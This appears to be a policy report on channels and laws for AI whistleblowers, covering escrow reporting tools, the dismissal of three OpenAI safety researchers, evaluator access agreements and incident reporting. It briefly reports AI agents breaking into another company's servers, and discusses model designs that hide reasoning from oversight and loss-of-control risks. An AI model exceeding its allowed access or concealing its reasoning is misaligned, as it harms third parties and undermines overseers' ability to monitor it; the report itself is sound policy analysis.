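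The designers needed a way for someone to prove that she works at a company without revealing who she is. A work email address would prove it but also give her name. Logging in through Facebook or Google would tell those companies about her. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, from the Applied Social Media Lab, sets out a workflow in which the system first checks that a report comes from a real insider. It then encrypts the report so that nobody can read it, and unlocks it only when enough other people have reported the same subject at the same company.

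In the process Psst describes, depositors can tag a written account with their organisation, their department and the type of concern, and Psst's lawyers search the tags for matches by hand. When they find a match, a lawyer decrypts the accounts to confirm it, then contacts each depositor separately to discuss legal options. Depositors don't learn each other's names or what the others wrote. Nothing becomes public unless they agree, and legal privilege covers the accounts in the meantime.

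According to TIME, Psst co-founder Jennifer Gibson plans to replace the manual search with a closed AI model. A lawyer would then read an account only if someone else had raised a similar concern. Fewer people would see each account, but workers would have to trust a matching system whose mistakes might be hard to notice.

### When nobody else comes forward

The most obvious way for an escrow to fail is that a second report never arrives. Suppose *n* people know about a problem, and each deposits an account with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance of at least two deposits is 1 minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

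1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ − *nd*(1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻¹

If five people know about a problem and each has a 20 percent chance of depositing an account of it, there is a 33 percent chance that nobody does, a 41 percent chance that exactly one does and the account is not released, and a 26 percent chance that at least two do, which makes a match.

An escrow can still reveal more problems than a channel that acts on one report, if it makes people much more willing to report. In the table's invented example, 5 percent of the people who know about a problem would report it directly and 20 percent would use the escrow.

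| People who know | Chance of at least one direct report | Chance of a match in the escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 93% |

With these numbers, the escrow is much better for a problem that a whole department can see and slightly worse for one that only three people know about. Companies that keep projects secret from most of their staff will have more problems of the second kind. Real colleagues also don't decide independently. A frightening event might prompt several people to write at once, or the same fear might keep all of them silent.

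In the trial in Bangladeshi garment factories, production teams with one report of sexual harassment seldom had a second, which is a reason for caution here. Second reports may be more common at AI companies, because many people may witness a reckless decision about an AI model, whereas harassment often has a single victim.

Several other failures are possible:

- Two people may describe the same problem under different tags, so that nobody connects them. Broader tags would catch more real matches but also pair unrelated complaints.
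- The danger may grow while the first account waits. An escrow is a poor place for an urgent warning.
- A manager could deposit a decoy. If a lawyer then contacts him about a match, he learns that someone on his staff has written to Psst, even though he never sees the name. Checking that depositors are real insiders would not stop him, because he is one.
- A match protects people less when few of them could have known. An employer who sees two accounts from a team of four may punish all four.

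Psst's reliance on lawyers reduces some of these risks. A lawyer who speaks to both depositors may notice that one of them is fishing for information. Depositors can also get legal help straight away instead of waiting for a match, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. But someone has to hold a list of companies, departments and complaints, along with contact details for everyone who wants to hear about a match.

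The safety of using either service also depends on how closely employers watch their staff. Psst warns that even a personal phone may be unsafe if it has a workplace app on it. TIME notes that companies are restricting who can see information, installing monitoring software and using AI to look for unusual behaviour. AI monitoring is probably a greater concern for staff at AI companies than for most workers.

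### What the companies publish

By the summer of 2025, only OpenAI among six leading AI developers had published its internal whistleblowing policy, and only after the dispute over its exit agreements. The other five said they had internal channels and protection against retaliation, but outsiders could not read the terms. None of the major companies published data on how well their channels worked, such as the substantiation rates that NAVEX publishes for its clients as a group.

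Publishing whistleblowing policies would also help staff. One employee told campaigners that even asking about the procedure felt uncomfortable. Another expected subtle consequences for using it, rather than dismissal. Employees can read a policy on a public website at home, without anyone at work wondering why.

Many companies have written safety commitments that go further than the law requires. An employee who reports a breach of one may have no legal protection unless a statute covers the report or the company's policy gives her a right she can enforce in court. Some new laws cover such reports, including one that California passed in 2025. An outside vendor could hide her name, but the company would still decide what to do about the report.

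### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two outside safety organisations examine its records of the incident: METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact. METR published its report in late August.

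About five weeks later, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins with a disagreement about model design. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check what the models are doing. Balesni and Korbak worried that new designs would hide this reasoning, and Balesni helped write a proposal that companies agree not to build such designs. He says he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. METR had also hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face inquiry, and Korbak was in touch with him about the inquiry.

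On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

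OpenAI says its investigation found that the employees it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

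The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say they were not the source of the leak and had no motive for it, because the article undermined their own work. Each describes a different conversation with the company:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. He replied in public that talking to METR was his job.
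- Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and, she says, failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

If Wang's description is right, contact with METR cannot explain all three dismissals, because the reason OpenAI gave her had nothing to do with METR. But OpenAI's explanation has gaps. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves it unclear what she did wrong. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to communication with METR, but the company's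 comment to NPR seems to imply that work with an outside evaluator was at least part of the problem.

### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, and they say the company never told them in writing. It may have good reasons for its silence. Employers often avoid discussing dismissals for legal reasons, and describing a leaked secret could make the leak worse. METR declined to comment. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

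Some of the evidence may no longer exist. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they protect people whose phones are stolen. But once the messages are gone, neither the researchers nor OpenAI can use them to show whether the researchers kept the company's secrets. Psst encourages people to leave a Signal contact for similar security reasons. Workers who talk to outsiders can protect themselves this way, but an employer investigating a leak can see these precautions as concealment.

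The two sides also disagree about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing policies for the Hugging Face inquiry as the work went on. The policies, with their dates, could largely settle this. It would also help to know whether other employees talked to outside researchers on Signal and kept their jobs. In Godsey's case, the appeals court had evidence that colleagues with similar attendance records had gone unpunished. Nobody has published such a comparison for OpenAI.

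Commentators have mostly sided with the researchers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Psst's co-founder Amber Scorah (2026) argue that the firings show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch co-founded AIWI, so two of the three writers run services that staff would need more if they stopped trusting their employers. Zvi is sympathetic to the researchers in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but still allows for anything from a pretext to a justified dismissal. OpenAI's history makes a pretext easier to believe, though it does not establish what happened in 2026. In 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak, and he says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board.

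### An evaluator that needs the company's consent

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, METR could not protect the people it had dealt with, because it had no power over OpenAI's personnel decisions. It also needed OpenAI's permission for any further work there. Needing such permission gives an evaluator a reason to stay quiet when a company fires one of its contacts, though METR may not have known enough to comment.

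Hiding names would not have helped Korbak either. OpenAI had made him the contact, so *q*, the chance of identification, was already 100 percent. He needed a lower *r*, for example through a written list of what he could tell METR and a promise not to punish him for telling it. American railways make a similar promise when they agree not to discipline people who report close calls. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is secondhand and he is a party to the dispute, but fear is a natural reaction to seeing three colleagues lose their jobs for reasons nobody has explained.

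The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. In October it announced the results of a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers had examined its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These agreements offer much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised outside evaluators in September. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the projects are short and narrow and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

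Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a broader offer a month earlier. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. The table compares these terms with those Apollo accepted at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
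|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic tells staff to share information, with some exceptions | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
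| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The rule about talking to staff makes Apollo unsuitable as a channel for reports. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo with a worry, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they can discuss it properly. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, on why such conversations are useful: "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly. At Millstone, the nuclear regulator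 required an overseer that workers could approach themselves.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what someone has said. If only a few people knew about it, OpenAI may be able to guess who talked.

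Anthropic's terms seem better for staff, since they encourage people to talk to METR and set out exceptions in advance. One exception is model architecture, which Anthropic says has a high risk of leaking. Balesni and Korbak were worried about architecture. Under this exception, an Anthropic employee who thought a new design would hide a model's reasoning could not describe that design to METR.

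## AI whistleblower law in 2025 and 2026: who may receive a protected report

Whistleblower laws can override confidentiality agreements, but they generally protect a report only if it goes to a recipient listed in the law, usually the employer, a government agency or a legislator. Outside evaluators and nonprofits are rarely listed, so these laws would probably not protect an employee who told METR about a design that her company had put off limits.

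A protected disclosure is a report whose subject and recipient make it illegal for an employer to punish the worker for making it. A worker can make one through an intermediary who is not a protected recipient. If a lawyer delivers her account to a regulator, she has reported to the regulator. But if she tells a nonprofit and it does not pass the account on, she has probably not made a protected disclosure.

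| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | Who may receive it | Anonymity | After retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law | Government; managers or colleagues who can investigate | State hotline, confidential at first | Lawsuit; penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle the gravest risks | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General; federal authorities; managers or colleagues who can investigate | Large developers must accept anonymous reports | Lawsuit; court orders; legal fees |
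| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees; some contractors | Violations of law; dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors; public bodies | No channel required | Lawsuit; reinstatement; back pay |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and some helpers | Breaches of the AI Act, among others | Employer's channel; authorities; sometimes the public | AI Office accepts anonymous reports | Employer must justify its action |
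| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees; contractors | Federal violations; dangers; weak security | Managers; federal agencies; Congress | No channel required | Reinstatement; double back pay |

### California

Most of the companies that train the most capable models have their headquarters in California. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the AI law research group LawAI, therefore calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for workers at these companies. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, California courts presume that the report was the reason unless the employer rebuts this.

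Section 1102.5 also applies when an employer merely believes that an employee has gone to the government or may do so. This is similar to the rule on suspicion in Anita Godsey's case, but it also covers reports that nobody has made yet. It could matter to someone who has left an account in Psst's digital safe and is waiting for a match. She has not reported to anyone on the list, but if her company finds out about the account and fires her because it expects her to go to the authorities, she can argue that the section protects her.

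The main gap in section 1102.5 is that it protects only reports of lawbreaking. LawAI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that users can trick a model into giving extremely effective help with a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway without breaking any law, the section does not protect an employee who warns the government.

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI pointed out that an earlier draft did not cover a model that gives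 terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and the final law does not either.

SB 53 also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while working on a model's speed may not qualify, and a contractor does not.

But SB 53 indirectly helps these other employees. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its own framework may now be breaking state law, which any employee can report under section 1102.5.

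Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on the investigation and what it has done, and every quarter it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

To send monthly updates to an employee who reports anonymously, a company needs something like the case number and PIN that a hotline vendor issues. SB 53 does not require an outside vendor, and a vendor would still be running the company's own process. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that the board govern the channel, independently of executives and the legal team. Employees can also skip the company and call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

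None of this makes METR a permitted recipient. Even if SB 53 covers a safety researcher's job, it does not protect conversations with an outside evaluator, like those at issue in the OpenAI dismissals, unless the evaluator is only passing a report to the authorities.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature dropped whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft, so workers have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry.

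Section 740 protects many AI workers better than SB 53 does. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without requiring a minimum number of deaths or a particular kind of accident. It also covers reports of legal violations, which will include breaches of the RAISE Act once that act's duties apply. In 2026, New York's Attorney General called for complaints about AI, and a worker who responds is reporting to the kind of public body that section 740 requires.

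Before going to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. She is exempt if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably expects the supervisor to destroy evidence. The rule gives companies a chance to fix problems, but it makes an intermediary that hides names less useful, because the supervisor will already know who raised the problem.

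### The European Union

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit a report without giving their names, then track its progress and answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox. Ganz and Koch, who advised the Office on the tool, argue that any agency receiving such reports needs ready access to technical experts who can evaluate them.

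The tool opened before the legal protection began. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, extended the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act from August 2, 2026. People who used the tool before then had to rely on anonymity, unless the breach also fell into a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety.

The Directive protects people who report and also "facilitators", individuals who confidentially help someone to report in a work-related context. A colleague or union representative could qualify, but an adviser at an outside nonprofit might not, because the definition ties the help to the workplace. The Directive also protects workers who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

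An engineer in San Francisco could use the EU's tool to report an American company that sells its model in Europe, but she would probably struggle to use the Directive to challenge a dismissal in California. Section 1102.5 may not help either, because it covers violations of U.S. federal, state and local law, so the tool's anonymity may be her only real protection.

### The federal bill

Federal law protects railway staff, food workers and people who complain to OSHA, but it has no general whistleblower protection for workers at private companies. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover AI companies. It would protect workers who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or the company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Workers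 could make these reports to a supervisor, someone else in the company with power to investigate, a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress, according to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025).

The remedies are much stronger than those in section 11(c), the workplace safety law that gives a worker 30 days to complain. A worker would have six years to file a claim, and sometimes longer if she learned the important facts late. She would have to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. If she won, she could get her job back with twice the lost pay. A confidentiality agreement could not waive these rights, and the company could not force her into private arbitration.

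*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by AIWI, supports the bill but finds several gaps, two of which concern intermediaries. The bill does not cover an outside evaluator's staff, who might discover that a developer has published only its favourable test results. They work for the evaluator, which often has a partnership with the developer instead of a paid contract. The bill also does not expressly protect someone who helps a colleague make a report.

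Congress has closed a gap like the first one before. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. For AI, Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

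They also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which the drafters may have included to give companies a chance to deal with a danger first. A worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to a superficial fix and argue that the report was not protected.

Two AIWI publications from the same month, both co-written by Koch, differ on whether the law should protect public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect it when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch advise against such a rule for the United States because it would be unprecedented there.

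The bill has wide support but has not passed. Twenty-two groups wrote to the Senate's health and labour committee in favour of it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Grassley chairs a different committee, which may be why he has looked for other ways to get its protections into law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In late September he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

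The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still trying that month to add provisions on other subjects to the defence bill. If the protections don't become law through either bill before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

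### Outside verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would require the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess how they manage catastrophic risks. This verifier looks like a natural intermediary. It would have a right to see records and speak to staff, and it would send its reports to the government and the company at the same time, as Little Harbor did at Millstone. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend use of the model.

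But the bill neither gives staff a way to bring concerns to the verifier nor bans retaliation. The company must give the verifier access to staff on request, which is better than the list of pre-approved staff that Apollo accepted at OpenAI. An employee who is not asked for an interview would have to approach the verifier at her own risk. The company may remove personal details before publishing the report, but the verifier gives it the full version, and the bill does not require the verifier to hide its sources from the company.

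The bill includes a confidential way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents to a Commerce Department official, and an employee could presumably use it. The official must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review one from the public, so an employee's report might not be reviewed. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, covering events such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over it, and many worrying decisions would not count.

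Passing both federal bills would help, because breaches of the FRONTIER Act would become violations of federal law that workers could report under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act and co-sponsors the whistleblower bill. Even then, the list of recipients would not include private verifiers. A worker who confided in one could argue that she was assisting an investigation, which the whistleblower bill protects, but a court might not agree.

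The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The office of Lori Trahan, the bill's other main sponsor, says federal law would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Whistleblower protection is not one of the listed subjects, so SB 53's anonymous process might survive. Section 1102.5 should survive too, because it is not specific to AI companies, and it would protect Californians who report breaches of the new federal rules.

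Under a later explanation from Trahan's office, dated November 19, more protective state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Obernolte had said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December on a combined package.

### Lawyers who carry the report

A lawyer is the private intermediary that American law accommodates best. Under the SEC's whistleblower programme, someone can report a breach of securities law without telling the agency who she is, but to qualify for a reward she must do it through a lawyer:

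1. She completes the SEC's form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer.
2. The lawyer checks her identity, reviews the form and sends the SEC a version without her name.
3. The lawyer keeps the signed original. The SEC can demand it if it suspects that she knowingly lied.
4. If the tip leads to a reward, she must reveal her identity to the SEC before it pays her.

An anonymous report made through a lawyer gives the SEC some of the advantages of a confidential one. Investigators can send questions through the lawyer throughout the case, and the signed form discourages false claims. But the report must concern a breach of securities law. An employee could use this route if her company told investors that a model had passed safety tests it had failed. If the company told investors the truth and released the model anyway, the SEC would have little reason to act.

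South Korea has applied a similar idea to a much wider range of subjects since 2018. Its law on public interest whistleblowers covers breaches of a long list of statutes on matters such as health, safety and the environment. A worker's lawyer can report to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission in the lawyer's own name and submit the worker's identity in a sealed file, which the commission may not open without the worker's consent. The commission also provides lawyers who can do this for free.

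If the employer later punishes the worker, she can have the sealed file opened to prove that she made the report and when. Complete anonymity would not give her that proof. If she reports anonymously to the SEC, her lawyer holds the proof. In either country, she may still need evidence that the employer knew or suspected that she was the source.

### Trade secrets

Companies have a reasonable objection to broad whistleblower laws. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could hire a rival's employee and learn the rival's secrets under the pretence of whistleblowing. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone copy it.

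LawAI proposes limiting who receives the information. A 2016 federal law already protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A secure government office for AI reports would reduce the risk further, particularly if the law protected only reports made through that office. That restriction would be a serious drawback for workers who distrust the government, and it would rule out most intermediaries.

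Under the 2016 law, a lawyer is also a safer first contact than an evaluator or a nonprofit. The law allows disclosure to an official "either directly or indirectly", which might cover a report that a nonprofit passes on, but a worker who relied on this would be taking a risk. Neither route clearly covers a danger that breaks no law. A statute meant to encourage reports of such dangers needs to extend the immunity to those reports. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure.

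The objection is much weaker when workers can use a channel without revealing the secret. A worker can ask Third Opinion's experts a general question, or tell the authorities that a company skipped a required test without describing how the model works. The objection is strongest for concerns like Balesni and Korbak's about new model designs, where the design itself is the evidence.

### Thirty whistleblowers

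*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines past whistleblowing cases drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each one, Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the outcome. When they could not establish a fact, they gave a range, counting all unclear cases as "no" for the lower end and "yes" for the upper end.

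| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

All four people who sought anonymity got it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Both had leaked American government secrets, so their cases are weak evidence about reporting a safety problem through a lawyer.

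The 13 percent figure is a poor guide to how many workers want anonymity. Among NAVEX's clients, more than half of reports are anonymous. Both lists contain well-known whistleblowers, and people who stay anonymous are less likely to become well known. Beri and Baker recognise this bias and suggest that stress may also have kept people from protecting themselves. That is possible, but the study they mainly rely on does not show that stress affected how people reported. It found that half of its 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers had stress-related health problems.

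The retaliation figure may be too high for the same reason, since a dismissal or a death threat is more newsworthy than a manager who listens. The sample also contains only people who reported successfully. It leaves out those who decided the risk was too great, the people a new channel would most need to persuade. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by studying colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little information to publish.

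A separate study of 30 whistleblowers also found a shift towards outside recipients, which strengthens the evidence for it. Half of them first reported inside their organisation, and most of that half later went outside it. A law that protects only internal reports would therefore leave many whistleblowers unprotected once they reported elsewhere.

### An office that pays rewards

Beri and Baker propose a government office for AI whistleblowers, modelled partly on the SEC's. It would accept anonymous tips through lawyers or an online platform, investigate them, and advise people unsure whether they had seen a violation. It would pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty. The SEC pays between 10 and 30 percent, and its programme led to more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

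Money was a motive in only eight of the 30 cases, while at least 26 people had moral reasons. But only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the sample cannot show how many others would have reported for a reward. Beri and Baker rely more on a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. It also found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens people's moral motives.

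A reward increases the benefit of reporting but doesn't change the expected loss. To outweigh that loss for AI staff, it would have to be large. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. Thirty percent of a single $1 million penalty would be $300,000, or between six and seven months of that pay. The FRONTIER Act would allow a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a 30-day violation could produce a reward of up to $9 million if the law offered the same share. Neither the current bill nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers a reward.

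Rewards also help pay for intermediaries. A lawyer who expects a share of a large award can represent a whistleblower who cannot pay, and the lawyer keeps the whistleblower's name from the agency.

The usual objection to rewards is that they attract false tips. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to companies' behaviour as long as they fail, because a company that obeys the rules will still avoid penalties. But false tips do take up investigators' time. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say only 30 to 50 staff sort the tips, which works out to roughly 500 or more each. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, but each one might take an expert much longer to assess.

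A harder problem is that the reward is a share of a penalty, and there is no penalty unless the company broke a rule. The office could pay an employee who showed that her company had lied about its safety tests, but not one who reported a dangerous model that the law allowed the company to release.

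## Reporting unsafe AI deployments through an intermediary

AI whistleblower laws mostly cover people who build AI models. Many more people work with AI systems that someone else built, such as nurses whose hospital uses an AI tool to rank patients, drivers of partly automated vehicles, and content moderators who check an AI filter's decisions. An intermediary could take safety reports from both, but the two groups know different things and face different risks.

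An AI developer's staff may know that the company skipped a test or released a model despite a bad result. People who work with a deployed system see its mistakes, sometimes before the developer does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A nurse who uses such a system can usually describe a mistake without revealing a trade secret, and dozens of her colleagues may have seen the same thing. An engineer at a frontier developer (a company training the most capable general-purpose models) may be one of a handful of people who know about a problem.

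### What people who work with AI can use now

Many American hospitals send reports of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation (PSO), an outside body that looks for patterns across several hospitals. Congress set up the system in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, partly because doctors and hospitals feared that patients' lawyers would use candid reports against them. A report that a hospital prepares for a PSO and sends to it is privileged, which means lawyers generally cannot obtain it or use it in a lawsuit. The PSO must also keep it confidential. The fear of lawsuits seems to be real, since Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports in this way.

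The privilege covers the report but not the facts behind it. A patient's lawyer can still get the medical record, and a nurse can still tell a regulator what she saw. The Act also bars a hospital from punishing a worker for reporting in good faith to a PSO, or to the hospital with the intention that the information reach a PSO. If the hospital does so, the worker can sue for reinstatement and back pay. Few private intermediaries have this legal status.

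A patient safety organization (PSO) cannot make a hospital fix anything. The hospital usually chooses and pays the PSO, and the confidentiality rules in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act limit what the PSO can tell a regulator.

In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose partners include health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends that hospitals set up "voluntary, blinded reporting" of AI safety events, such as unsafe recommendations, biased outputs or a sharp drop in performance after an update. The hospital records the event in its own incident system, removes identifying details, and sends the rest to a patient safety organisation or another independent organisation that can warn other hospitals. If the tool is a regulated medical device, the hospital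 should also report the event through the Food and Drug Administration's channels.

"Blinded" here means other hospitals do not learn which hospital or patient was involved. The guidance offers no way for a nurse to hide her name from her own employer. Joint Commission and CHAI also hope that voluntary reporting will make new regulation less likely, which probably matters more to hospitals than to nurses. They gave CHAI's planned Health AI Registry as an example of such reporting. CHAI's *Building Trust Together* later described it as a public registry for model cards, which are standard descriptions of AI tools, with a shared intake route for vendors and health systems. That seems closer to a catalogue than to a channel for nurses to report concerns.

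Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to the form its staff already use for safety reports, according to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). When a report is flagged, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team work with the people responsible for the tool to find the cause and choose a fix. Severe cases go to senior AI leadership, and complaints that are not safety events, such as awkward design, go into a separate database. Economou works for the Duke programme, and the paper describes the process rather than its results. The flag depends on staff knowing that AI was involved, and Joyce and colleagues warn that they may not, because awareness of these tools varies and software updates can change the risks.

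Drivers and content moderators have fewer options. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and a driver can complain directly to the road safety regulator, but neither route goes through an intermediary. Content moderators often work for outsourcing firms rather than for the platform whose AI they check, so even a good employer hotline may send their reports to the wrong company. CIRAS, the British railway scheme, avoids this problem by sending each report to the company responsible.

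### Incident sharing and its gaps

In autumn 2024, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened a website where it invited anyone to report an attack on an AI system or an accident involving one (MITRE, 2024). MITRE removes identifying details and shares the rest with a group of trusted organisations. An organisation that submits an incident may get to join the group, which gives it a reason to contribute. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) compares the scheme to MITRE's database for sharing aviation safety data.

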